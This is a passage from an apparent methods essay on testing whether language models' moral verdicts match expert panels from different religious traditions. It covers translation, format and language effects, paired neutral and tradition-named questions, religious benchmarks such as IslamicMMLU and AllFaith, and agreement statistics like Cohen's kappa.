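The reversal is a good reason to include cases that don't highlight the morally relevant details, though its cause is uncertain because the experiments also differed in other ways. The second set of cases was new, so the models could no longer benefit from having seen the cases in training. The public's answers came from new people, and most raters now lived in Britain rather than North America. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case, which made the public harder for the models to outperform.

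As in the comparison of GPT-4o with Appiah, the raters were lay people, most of them Christian or without a religion. They couldn't certify that a model's answer included what a Maliki jurist would notice. A cross-tradition study can reuse the five questions, but experts from each tradition should judge the answers.

### What the experts can answer

Suppose six jurists have to answer yes or no about a new kind of loan, and they split three to three. Perhaps their school really is divided. But perhaps all six think the answer depends on whether the borrower may cancel, and each has guessed. The answer sheet should therefore offer more than "acceptable" and "unacceptable":

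- **"Not a moral matter."** Some traditions have rules about food or dress that others regard as custom.
- **"Depends on a fact not given."** The expert names the fact and says how it would change the answer.
- **"My tradition is divided."** The expert describes the main positions. If most of the jurists choose this, a model that states flatly that the loan is forbidden has misdescribed the school, even if each jurist privately agrees with it.
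- **"My tradition would not settle this in this way."** This is the option that the Buddhist teacher in the previous section needed.

A tradition may also have finer categories than the common scale. Islamic law traditionally sorts acts into obligatory, recommended, neutral, discouraged and forbidden. A discouraged act is allowed but better avoided, which a two-way answer can't express. Jurists can record their answers in these categories, as long as the organisers decide beforehand how each category translates into the common scale.

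If the form asks for a sentence or two of reasons and the source of any ruling, the organisers can compare reasons later. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva had models explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts changed. The experts and the model should therefore follow the same order. Asking for the verdict first is safer for people, since writing a justification may change their minds. Many current models reason before answering regardless of the order requested, so the organisers should report how much reasoning they allowed.

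Experts should answer alone, before seeing the model's verdicts or one another's, and without knowing which tradition supplied each case. Each expert should get the cases in a different random order, because order affected even professional philosophers' verdicts in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments. If the experts also grade written answers, the organisers should hide who wrote them and edit them into a similar style. Kilov and colleagues did not match the styles and acknowledge that this may have influenced their raters.

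### Translating the cases

Health researchers have a standard procedure for translating questionnaires. *The supportive care needs survey short form 34 (SCNS-SF34)* describes it for a Nepali version of a cancer-care survey. Two translators work separately, and the team combines their versions. Two more translators, who haven't seen the original, translate the result back. A committee of language and subject experts compares all the versions, and then 30 to 40 people from the target population try the questionnaire.

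Researchers often skip the later steps of translation. *A COSMIN-based systematic review of the measurement properties of cross-cultural versions* covers five translations of a questionnaire about obsessively healthy eating. Only two had a committee review, two had a trial, and one completed every step.

Committee review is probably the most important step for moral cases. Arabic has a fairly neutral modern word for bank interest, *fa'ida*, as well as *riba*, the word for the forbidden kind. A translator who chooses *riba* has answered the question for the jurist. Translating back may not reveal this, since both words can reasonably be translated as "interest", but a committee that includes a jurist would catch it. *Assessing HPV-related quality of life among Iranian women* describes a committee that checked whether the words, concepts and context matched in a Persian health survey, and moral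 cases need the same three checks.

Even when a case is translated perfectly, its original answers still reflect the moral views of the people who gave them. If Americans answered the English version, scoring a model's Arabic answers against theirs measures whether the model gives American verdicts in Arabic. Arabic-speaking experts have to judge the translated case themselves.

### Language alone can change a model's verdict

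Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 conflicts from the same Reddit forum in English and in Chinese translation. On posts whose authors the forum had blamed, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 blamed the author over 20% less often in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. The models were lenient even in English. By majority vote, they excused 36.0% of the people the forum blamed and blamed only 9.9% of those it excused. The cause of the language shift remained unclear because DeepSeek had translated the posts as well as judging them, and the study used a single prompt.

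The same three researchers, Li, Kang and De Bie, followed this up in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which varied the story's language separately from the language of the model's written reasoning. Across nine models, changing the story's language moved the share of authors blamed by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and changing the reasoning language moved it by 7.2. On 1,048 cases of Chinese origin, the figures were 3.3 and 6.9. The pattern held when they used Google Translate, so the original translator didn't cause it. It isn't clear that Chinese moral norms caused it either, because the models' reasoning in Chinese was only about a quarter as long.

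These averages understate how many verdicts changed. If ten authors go from blamed to excused and ten others go from excused to blamed, the share blamed stays the same even though 20 verdicts changed. In the set of cases that affected each model more, between 16% and 37% of its verdicts changed across the language conditions, depending on the model.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. One of their datasets, UniMoral, has cases and majority verdicts collected separately from speakers of each language, so translation can't explain the results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the verdicts, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

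The Hindi result could reflect a failure to handle the question or the answer format, rather than show that the models share English speakers' morals and not Hindi speakers'. A model that always chose the same one of two options would score about 0.33 on this measure if the set were evenly split. The cases also differed between languages, with only 194 in each, and some sets may have been harder. On cases of Chinese origin, the ranking of languages means very little, because even the best language, Russian, scored 0.51, which is about what guessing would give on an evenly split set.

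### Answer formats and the yes-no bias

A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?" Huang (2026) tested whether ten recent models do this, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials, in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Let *p*₊ be how often the model endorses an action when endorsing it means answering "yes", and *p*₋ how often it does so when that means answering "no". The yes-no bias is *p*₊ − *p*₋, and the underlying leaning is *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1.

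Suppose a model endorses the neighbour's loan 20% of the time when asked whether it approves, and 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Its bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no", and its leaning is zero. An evaluator would report that the model sides with the jurists after asking only the first question, or with the theologian after asking only the second.

Flipping the question reveals a bias but doesn't identify its source, because "yes" may also be the first option printed. Huang therefore varied the question and the order of the options independently. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 out of a possible 1. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 was a pull towards whichever option came last.

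Some models pass the flipped-question test but are still biased. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with no reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced the labels and their order, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In the yes-no format, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out. More reasoning reduced some of these effects but didn't reliably remove them.

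The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had no strong leaning. This complicates cross-tradition work, because contested cases are the most likely to show whose morality a model matches.

Huang's best remedy was to let the model answer in free text and have a second model record which option the first had chosen. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite decisions. Free text was harder to classify for Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose two human annotators agreed on only 66% of answers when sorting them into five categories of blame, but on 89% when deciding only whether the narrator was at fault. Free text seems to work well when the case sets out two clear courses of action, and less well when the recorder has to make fine distinctions.

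### Which repeat runs are needed

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report figures that help in judging whether a change in a model's verdicts is large. The figures all come from cases whose underlying conflict stayed the same.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt, three runs) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The style or point of view of the story | 24.3% |
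| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message, which sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
| Free text instead of fixed options | 55.0% |

The first row is the noise floor. Three runs are too few to measure it for a single case, because a model that answers "acceptable" 60% of the time will give three identical answers in 28% of three-run tests (0.6³ + 0.4³). The chance of ten identical answers is under 1%. Setting the model to always give its most probable answer makes the repeats agree, but the answer can still change when the format does.

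The organisers need to repeat the identical prompt, ask the question in both directions, present the options in both orders, include a free-text version and test every language on the panel before they attribute any difference to morals. They should then recalculate the difference within each format. Suppose a model matches the theologians on 78 of 100 cases and the jurists on 70, a gap of eight points. If the gap in four other formats is 11, 3, −2 and −6, nobody can say which group the model is closer to. If it stays between six and ten, the format probably doesn't explain it.

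### A protocol for three traditions

The hospital in the previous section has seven Catholic, seven Sunni Muslim and six Sikh experts. Working in English, Arabic and Punjabi, it could proceed as follows.

1. **State the claim.** Write down the claim to be tested and the result that would count as failure.
2. **Choose 48 new cases.** Twelve cover shared ground, 18 cover known conflicts (six for each pair of traditions), and the experts supply 18 (six from each tradition).
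3. **Vet the wording.** Three further experts, one from each tradition, list the necessary facts and remove loaded words. They don't take part in the judging.
4. **Translate.** Follow the full procedure, with all three vetters on the committee. In each language, 30 people retell a few cases in their own words, to show whether they understood the facts.
5. **Fix the rules.** Before running the model, settle the scoring, including how each tradition's own categories fit the common scale.
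6. **Collect the experts' judgments.** Each expert works alone, in two sittings and in a random order, without knowing who supplied a case. They choose from the six options, then give a reason and any source. A month later, they judge six of the cases again.
7. **Run the model.** Start with questions that name no tradition, and keep questions that do for a separate run. Ask whether the act is acceptable and whether it is unacceptable, with the options in both orders, ten times each. In three languages, this takes 5,760 runs. Ten free-text answers per case and language add 1,440.
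8. **Record the free-text answers.** Two models from different companies do this separately, and a person checks every disagreement and a random sample of the rest.
9. **Flag unstable cases.** List every case on which the model's usual verdict changes with the format or language, and report the scores with and without these cases. Simply deleting them would remove many of the contested cases and make the model look better than it is.

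## Separating the model's default from what it can do on request

Suppose the hospital's model answers that the neighbour's loan is acceptable, and all seven Sunni experts on the panel disagree. The model may have no information about *riba*, or it may be able to apply the rule well but have answered from another standpoint because nobody asked for an Islamic one. The first problem would rule the model out as a source on Islamic law, but a better-worded question might fix the second.

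Evaluators can separate a model's default from what it can do on request by asking every question twice. They ask a neutral question, which names no tradition ("Is this loan acceptable?"), and a tradition-named question, which adds one ("Is this loan acceptable according to Maliki law?"). The facts and the possible answers stay the same, and each question goes into a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence the other. The model's default is the position it takes on neutral questions.

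The neutral version calls for a verdict on what is right, while the version that names a tradition calls for a report of what that school teaches. If the claim is about what Maliki jurists teach, only the tradition-named score can count as a pass or a failure. The neutral score describes whose verdicts people get when they don't name a tradition, which matters for other reasons.

### Four possible outcomes

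| Neutral question | Tradition-named question | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the experts | Disagrees | The model doesn't know the teaching |
| Disagrees | Agrees | The model knows the teaching, but its default lies elsewhere |
| Agrees | Agrees | The default and the tradition coincide on this case |
| Agrees | Disagrees | The model has a wrong idea of the tradition |

Disagreement on both questions can also occur because the model refused to answer or because the experts themselves are divided on the case. Agreement on both proves little in everyday cases that nearly every tradition judges alike.

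The odd-looking result in the last row can easily occur. Suppose a shop sells a fridge for $500 in cash or $550 over a year. Most Sunni jurists allow the higher price if the buyer and seller agree on one of the two prices at the start. A model might call the sale acceptable when nobody mentions Islam, but call it forbidden under Islamic law because it treats any charge for delayed payment as *riba*. By the jurists' standards, only the default answer is right.

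Organisers have to compare a model's answers case by case, because averages can hide which answers changed. Suppose a model agrees with the jurists on 40 of 100 cases when the question is neutral and on 80 when it names the tradition. The model may have kept its 40 matches and gained 40 more, leaving 20 cases it gets wrong either way. If so, it probably lacks some knowledge of the tradition. Or it may have gained all 60 cases it had got wrong and lost 20 it had got right, in which case it probably exaggerates how far the tradition departs from its default.

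A rise in the score also needs a control. If the jurists forbid 36 of the hospital's 48 cases, a model that answers "forbidden" whenever it sees the word "Islam" will score 75% without knowing any law. To control for this, the test can include enough cases like the fridge, where the tradition is more permissive than an outsider would guess, and can name the other traditions too. Suppose the model matches the Sunni panel on 24 of 48 neutral questions and on 40 when the question names Sunni law. If it matches the Sunni panel on 25 when the question names Catholic teaching instead, the rise is specific to Islam. If it matches on 38, the model is mostly reacting to the mention of a religion. Asking all 48 cases neutrally and once for each of the three traditions makes 192 questions before any repeats.

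Even trivial edits can change a model's verdict, so a rise of a few points may also come from the extra words. The comparison is fairer if the neutral question includes an empty phrase of about the same length, such as "according to the facts above".

### The same design with people

Psychologists tried something very similar on people. The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest devised in the 1970s, presents dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. For each dilemma, people rank the four most important of twelve considerations. Their score depends on how much weight they give to moral principle rather than self-interest, approval or obeying the law. Rest took a higher score as a sign of more developed moral reasoning.

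Conservatives tended to score lower on the test than people on the left. In *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation*, Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) had students take it twice, once as themselves and once as a conservative or a radical would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as radicals. They could evidently recognise the considerations that earn a high score, but had ranked others higher when answering as themselves. Emler and colleagues concluded that the test was measuring political identity, and that a conservative's low score didn't show an inability to reason at a higher level.

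Rest and other defenders of the test replied that political outlook and moral reasoning overlap but are not the same. After researchers controlled for political views, scores were still related to education and to how well people understood moral arguments.

The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The experiment shows that a person who scores low under ordinary instructions may be able to score higher, and the reply shows that the low score can still be informative. Picking a radical's answer from a printed list is also much easier than making a radical's argument. Similarly, a model that picks the Maliki answer out of four options may be unable to apply Maliki reasoning to a loan that no manual describes, so some of the questions that name a tradition should present new cases and require a written answer.

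### The AI Christian Benchmark

Graham and Noble (2026) applied the paired design to 46 models in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, the French edition of the AI Christian Benchmark. The benchmark is a project of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant network. One neutral question asks whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully agrees to it, and its partner asks whether this is wrong *in Christianity*. Across all the models, the mean ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 on neutral questions and 3.9 on questions that mentioned Christianity.

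The neutral mean is 2.7 points short of full marks, and adding two words of context recovered 1.6 of those points, or 59%. So on average, more than half of the models' apparent failure at Christian ethics came from their default. The remaining 1.1 points are harder to interpret. Some may reflect ignorance, and others may be lost because the question names a religion whose churches disagree. If someone asks whether contraception within marriage is wrong "in Christianity", the accurate answer is that the Catholic Church teaches that it is and most Protestant churches don't. A grader with one church's teaching in mind could reasonably give that answer five points or three.

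The means also hide much variation. Graham and Noble report that ethics scores differ enormously across the Ten Commandments, and that American models depart especially far from Christian teaching on sex. A model's default could therefore look Christian on theft and secular on adultery, and the overall figure wouldn't reveal either.

The organisation's earlier report explains how it scores theology. For The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, published in 2025, seven Christian scholars edited the rubrics and graded seven models by hand. The seven questions were popular Google searches such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" A score of 65 out of 100 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of 80 or more meant that it also reflected the organisation's own founding documents and historic Protestant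 confessions. On that scale, a Catholic bishop's impeccable answer might stop somewhere in the seventies. None of the seven scholars' biographies mentions a Catholic or Orthodox post. (These thresholds belong to the 2025 theology test, and they don't tell anyone what 3.9 out of 5 means in the 2026 ethics test.)

The 2025 edition used only questions without added context. The Gospel Coalition reasoned that every model could score 100 if the prompt asked for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition, so it would learn nothing from adding that request. The 2026 ethics results suggest that this was too optimistic, at least when the added context is as brief as "in Christianity". A prompt that named a specific confession might work better.

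That first edition also sorted models by whether their answers guided readers towards the Christian faith or away from it. GPT-4o's answers were brief but consistent with the creed, and the edition criticised the model for surrounding them with qualifications and longer accounts of what other religions and non-believers think. It found Meta's Llama evasive because, when asked whether God exists, the model mostly replied that this is a deeply personal question. Both kinds of answer lose marks, as do answers that contradict Christianity, so two models with the same low score may need quite different corrections. A paired study should therefore record whether each answer to a neutral prompt takes the tradition's side, takes another side, sets out several views or declines to answer.

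A church body is the right judge of whether a model states that body's doctrine correctly when asked for it. The score it gives can't establish that the model misrepresents Christianity as a whole, and a low score on neutral prompts isn't an error unless the model was supposed to speak as a Christian by default. Graham and Noble write that they don't expect secular companies' models to give Christian answers unless someone asks, and that they are interested in the size of the gap.

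They also promote a remedy they call principled pluralism, which would let every tradition present its core convictions accurately and in depth. The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion* urges developers to train models on material that comes directly from the world's religions. A large gap between the two scores strengthens the case for this remedy. That is no reason to distrust the numbers, but having a second set of graders from a different church score the same answers would show how much of the 3.9 depends on the rubric.

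Other Christian evaluators worry more about defaults. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as instruments of "digital catechesis", meaning that they teach people how to think about God and morality while answering questions. If that is right, a model's ability to recite doctrine on request is little reassurance, since many users will never ask for it.

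### AllFaith and the absence of religion

An answer can also leave religion out entirely. Wingate, Carty and colleagues built the AllFaith benchmark to measure this (*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, 2026). Its 150 open-ended questions cover matters such as grief, marriage and honesty without referring to religion. Most came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest came from religious contributors, mainly Latter-day Saints.

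Wingate and colleagues put each question once to 27 models, with no system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer from 0, for no religious content, to 4, for a predominantly religious answer. A passing mention in a list of options was enough for a 1. The researchers then converted the grades to a two-point scale, 0 for no mention of religion and 1 for any mention. The mean was 0.084, so the average model brought up religion in about 13 of its 150 answers.

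For comparison, 1,125 US adults each rated ten questions from a pool of 343. They rated how strongly they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders if the question came up between two ordinary people. Ratings were generally around 3 ("maybe") on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Across the pool, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was 0.257, so expectations account for only about 7% of the variation in how much religion the models brought in (0.257² ≈ 0.066).

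This is decent evidence that models' default vocabulary is mostly secular, but part of the gap comes from how the questions were selected. Wingate and colleagues chose the final 150 because they showed the greatest mismatch between people and models. Only 32 or 33 people rated most questions, so some were probably chosen because their particular raters happened to have high expectations, and a fresh survey would bring those ratings down. They had earlier instructed a language model to keep only questions for which a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality, though the final set still includes a question about the age of the universe.

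The grading has at least one visible problem. In an example that the paper presents as free of religious content, GPT-5.4 advises someone troubled by past mistakes to consider talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The spiritual advisor seems to be the kind of passing mention that earns a 1. Small errors matter when the mean is this low. If the grader overlooked religion in four of every 100 answers, the true rate would be about 12% instead of 8%.

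Wingate and colleagues also contradict themselves about which questions models tend to answer without mentioning religion. In the abstract and discussion, they say that models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death and truth than on practical ones about grief or marriage. In the results section, they report that models scored lower on worldview and ethics than on grief and happiness. Until they resolve this, the benchmark can't be cited as evidence for either pattern.

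Even a perfect version would measure whether answers leave out religion, not whether religious experts would agree with them. One of the paper's sample questions comes from a person who is having an affair with a co-worker and wonders whether to stop. One model replies, "Your pastor would tell you to stop, but it's your life." Another replies that the person should end the affair, admit it and ask for forgiveness, because they made a promise. The first answer gets full marks for mentioning a pastor and the second gets nothing, although a panel of pastors, rabbis and imams would surely prefer the second. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric doesn't assess whether answers are correct or fit any set of values, and that a model may share a religion's values without mentioning it.

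Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) announced "significant biases and gaps" in how models address religion, but the paper itself says the results aren't evidence of anti-religious bias. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. AllFaith can't yet test this, because it has no questions on which mentioning religion would count against the model. It also has no matching versions of its questions that name the user's tradition. Adding "I'm a practising Catholic" to each question would show whether models leave out religion because they can't provide relevant religious content or because the user didn't mention it.

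### When every option is correct

A model's default can favour one part of a tradition over another. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about Islamic law. Each asks for a ruling without naming a school. The four options are the rulings of the four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), so all of them are correct. A model with no preference should choose each school's ruling about 200 times.

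The rulings come from 'Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's standard encyclopedia of the four schools. Language models extracted the rulings and drafted the questions. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University approved 207 of the 213 items sampled from the whole law section. The options were in random order.

The 26 models differed in their preferences among the four schools. Gemini 3 Flash chose them about equally often, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and the models that specialise in Arabic chose the Hanafi one 32–33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-square test to decide which of these preferences could be due to chance. The test takes the difference between the actual and expected counts for each school, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the four results. Because they were testing 26 models, they required a *p*-value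 below 0.05/26, or 0.0019, which corresponds to a chi-square of about 15. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 passed, with a chi-square of 16.06.

That can't be right if the test used all 800 answers. A 35.6% share of 800 is about 285 answers. The chi-square is smallest when the other three schools split the remaining 515 evenly, at about 172 each. The Hanbali count contributes (285 − 200)²/200 = 36, and the other three about 4 each. GPT-5.1's value is therefore at least 48, more than three times the threshold.

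The printed figure for Claude Opus 4.5, 16.06, leads to the same conclusion. With 800 answers, that value is possible only if no school has more than about 31% of them. Claude's answers would then be less lopsided than GPT-5.1's, yet Claude would be the only model to pass.

Abdelaal and colleagues most likely ran the test on percentages, as if each model had answered 100 questions. GPT-5.1's minimum would then be about 6, which is below the threshold of 15. This is an inference from the published numbers, because their paper doesn't say they did this. Excluding invalid answers could also reduce the total, but they would have had to exclude more than two thirds of GPT-5.1's answers to bring its minimum below 15.

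If the inference is correct, the printed values need to be multiplied by eight. Claude Opus 4.5 would go from 16.06 to about 128, and the Arabic-specialised models would come out at 21 or more. Gemini 3 Flash would go from 0.32 to about 2.6, which could easily occur by chance, so it would still appear balanced. Any model that gives one school 31% of its answers would exceed the corrected threshold, making school preferences much more common than the paper concludes. The correction would not affect the paper's finding that more accurate models tend to be more balanced (a correlation of −0.38), because multiplying every value by eight leaves a correlation unchanged.

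GPT-5.1's preference is real but modest, amounting to about one extra Hanbali ruling in every ten questions. A model can also favor particular schools on particular topics while splitting its answers evenly overall. It could always follow the Hanafis on prayer and the Malikis on marriage, for example, and still average 25% for each school. Many jurists would object to that, because they restrict mixing rulings from several schools to suit oneself. An even split also gives a Maliki user three answers in four from other schools.

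Because the prompt requires "the correct answer" as a single letter, the model also can't say that the schools differ, which is arguably the best answer. A model that picks the Hanbali option here might describe all four positions if it could write a paragraph.

### Does the default follow the knowledge?

IslamicMMLU also has questions that name a school, such as one on the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer. Comparing scores on these questions with the school preferences gives a rough version of the paired design.

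GPT-5.1, which leans Hanbali, answered 84.3% of the Hanbali questions correctly, against 82.9% for Maliki, 82.8% for Shafi'i and 77.3% for Hanafi. The published percentages fit a total of roughly 200 questions per school, so gaps of up to about seven points could be chance. The model evidently knows Maliki and Shafi'i rulings about as well as Hanbali ones and picks the Hanbali ones more often when nobody specifies. (GPT-5.1 also helped to write the benchmark's questions, which makes its own preference a little harder to interpret.)

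The Arabic-specialised models lean Hanafi, but four of the five scored lowest on Hanafi questions, though one did so by a trivial margin. Fanar got 67.5% of these questions right, against 76–79% for the other schools. Better knowledge of Hanafi law therefore doesn't seem to explain the lean. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the training data comes from the Gulf, where they say the Hanafi school predominates. But Saudi Arabia and Qatar are officially Hanbali, and the Maliki school is long established in several of their neighbours, so this explanation doesn't work either.

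Two other benchmarks test models only on questions that name a tradition. As Abdelaal and colleagues describe them, FiqhQA has 960 questions and answers sorted by school, and IslamicLegalBench has 718 items across seven schools. The main difference is that a single language model wrote FiqhQA's answers, whereas people compiled IslamicLegalBench's by hand and experts checked them.

This difference matters a great deal when measuring accuracy by school. Suppose the model that wrote the answer key got 5 of every 100 Hanbali rulings wrong and 20 of every 100 Maliki ones. A flawless Maliki jurist would score 80%, and a tested model that made the same 20 mistakes would score 100%. An evaluator who used FiqhQA to find the school on which a model is most accurate might instead find the school on which the answer-writing model was most accurate. Hand-compiled answers avoid this problem. IslamicLegalBench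 is also the better choice for testing legal reasoning, and it covers three schools that IslamicMMLU leaves out. But neither benchmark includes questions with several correct answers, so neither can reveal a model's default.

IslamicMMLU comes closest to testing both a model's default and what it can do on request, but it uses different questions for the neutral and school-named versions, and one set of topics may be harder for a model. Each of the 800 neutral questions already contains the right answer for every school, so asking each one four more times, naming a different school each time, would allow a comparison on the same questions. This would add 3,200 questions per model, and the jurists would only need to check the answers that so far only a language model has checked.

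## Measuring the model's agreement with each group

The scores in the examples so far are percentages of matching verdicts. Such a percentage depends partly on how often the model and the experts each condemn, so a model that gives every case the same verdict can score well.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if they answered independently at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A model that gives the same verdict on every case gets a kappa of 0.

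Suppose a model judges 100 cases and labels 60 of them "wrong". Two groups of experts judge the same cases, and for now we assume that the experts within each group agree on every case.

| | A: wrong | A: acceptable | B: wrong | B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong | 55 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Model: acceptable | 5 | 35 | 5 | 35 |

Like the model, Group A labels 60 of the 100 cases "wrong", and it agrees with the model on 90. They would agree on 52% of cases by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.79. Group B labels 40 cases "wrong" and agrees with the model on 70. Agreement by chance would be 48%, so kappa is 0.22/0.52 = 0.42.

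Pooling the groups gives 160 matches out of 200, or 80%, which isn't the correct rate for either group. The pooled figure also depends on how many experts are recruited from each group. With three experts from A for every one from B, it would be 85%, although the model hasn't changed. Pooling questions can hide large differences too. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models rated replies to users with psychosis. Their majority vote reached an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

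With 100 cases, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.67 to 0.91 for group A and from 0.25 to 0.60 for group B. With the hospital's 48 cases, B's interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.67, which is too wide to show much about how well the model agrees with that group. Because both groups judge the same cases, evaluators can test the difference between the two kappas directly. They repeatedly draw new sets of cases at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculate both kappas each time.

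Kappa is misleading when nearly every answer is the same. Two people checked 100 of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten stories and agreed in 98 cases that the rewrite had changed the intended feature, yet kappa was 0.00. One had answered "yes" all 100 times and the other 98 times, so they would be expected to agree 98% of the time by chance. Everyday cases that every tradition condemns will produce the same result, so evaluators should report the percentage agreement alongside each kappa. Some researchers use a coefficient that is less sensitive to uneven answers. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models handle the customs of 75 countries, uses Gwet's AC2 for its quality ratings because the great majority were 4s or 5s out of 5.

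### Which statistic fits

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort cases into categories. Its basic form counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so it is a poor choice for graded answers. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, two annotators reached kappas of 0.85 and 0.89 on yes-or-no criteria but only 0.20 and 0.29 on criteria with a five-point scale, partly because near misses counted as full disagreements.

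Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing answers, and it can count close but different answers as a small disagreement. This suits a panel of seven jurists, some of whom skip cases.

The two statistics also define chance differently. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) explains that kappa uses each judge's own rate of answering "wrong", while alpha treats judges as interchangeable and uses everyone's answers combined. A difference in strictness between judges therefore lowers alpha more than kappa. For the model and group B the effect is small (alpha is 0.40 and kappa is 0.42), but it can be large. If one expert rates every case 4 and another rates every case 2, kappa is 0 and alpha is about −1, even though they never rank any two cases in opposite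 orders. It makes sense to use alpha within a panel, where the experts are supposed to be interchangeable, and kappa between the model and an expert.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between the judges or from random error. An ICC of 0.80 means the cases account for four fifths of the variation. The version usually used for this work measures whether judges give the same number, so a judge who is always one point harsher than the others lowers the ICC.

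### The agreement ceiling

Many papers interpret kappa with a 1977 scale that labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement. Wong and colleagues object that fixed thresholds are unreasonable for subjective tasks. For instance, when people judge whether online comments are toxic, kappa usually falls between 0.2 and 0.4.

The agreement ceiling is a better comparison for the model's 0.42. If B's experts agree with one another at 0.45, the model agrees with them about as much as they agree with each other. If they agree at 0.80, they share something that the model lacks, and 0.42 is a real mismatch.

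In published comparisons, models sometimes agree with people almost as much as people agree with each other, but not always. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between people and a model that checks chatbot replies for violations of a rubric, compared with 0.76 between the people themselves. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two annotators who sorted answers into categories of blame reached 0.59 with each other, while a model doing the same task reached only 0.36 with one and 0.47 with the other.

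*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin et al., 2026) tested a model that judges whether chatbots break Chinese professional ethics in mental health conversations. Two experts labelled 100 conversations with a kappa of 0.83, then settled their differences by discussion. The model matched the settled labels on 87 conversations. The paper doesn't give a kappa for this, but its other figures imply about 0.72. That is lower than the experts' agreement with each other, though with 100 conversations the gap could be chance.

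A very low ceiling makes the comparison almost useless. A model that reached 0.20 on one of *PsychoSafe*'s graded criteria would match the human annotators, but this would not show that it had applied the criterion well.

A model can also exceed the ceiling. If three jurists each give their school's settled answer 85% of the time, err independently, and judge cases split evenly between forbidden and permitted, any two of them will agree on 74.5% of cases, for a kappa of 0.49. A model that always gives the settled answer will have a kappa of 0.70 with each jurist, which is the square root of 0.49. Its kappa with the three jurists' majority verdict will be 0.88, because when one jurist makes a mistake, the other two usually outvote it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found this pattern in real moral judgments: the best models reached about 0.85 with the human majority, while the annotators'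 agreement with one another was 0.755.

Evaluators therefore need to compare like with like. The 0.42 should be the average of the model's kappas with B's experts taken one at a time, since a kappa with their majority verdict would make the model look better against the same ceiling. By the square-root rule, a model that had fully grasped the shared view of experts who agree at 0.45 could reach about 0.67. A score of 0.42 is then as good as another expert's but well short of the best possible. (All this assumes that the experts do share one set of answers, which needs a test of its own.)

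### Comparing whole panels

A comparison between two traditions' panels has to account for how much the judges within each panel agree. Wong and colleagues' cross-replication reliability does this in two steps. They first pair each judge with every judge on the other panel and divide how often these pairs disagree about the same item by how often they would disagree if the items were shuffled. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the cross-kappa. Because the cross-kappa will be low if either panel is noisy, they then divide it by the square root of the product of the two panels' internal agreement.

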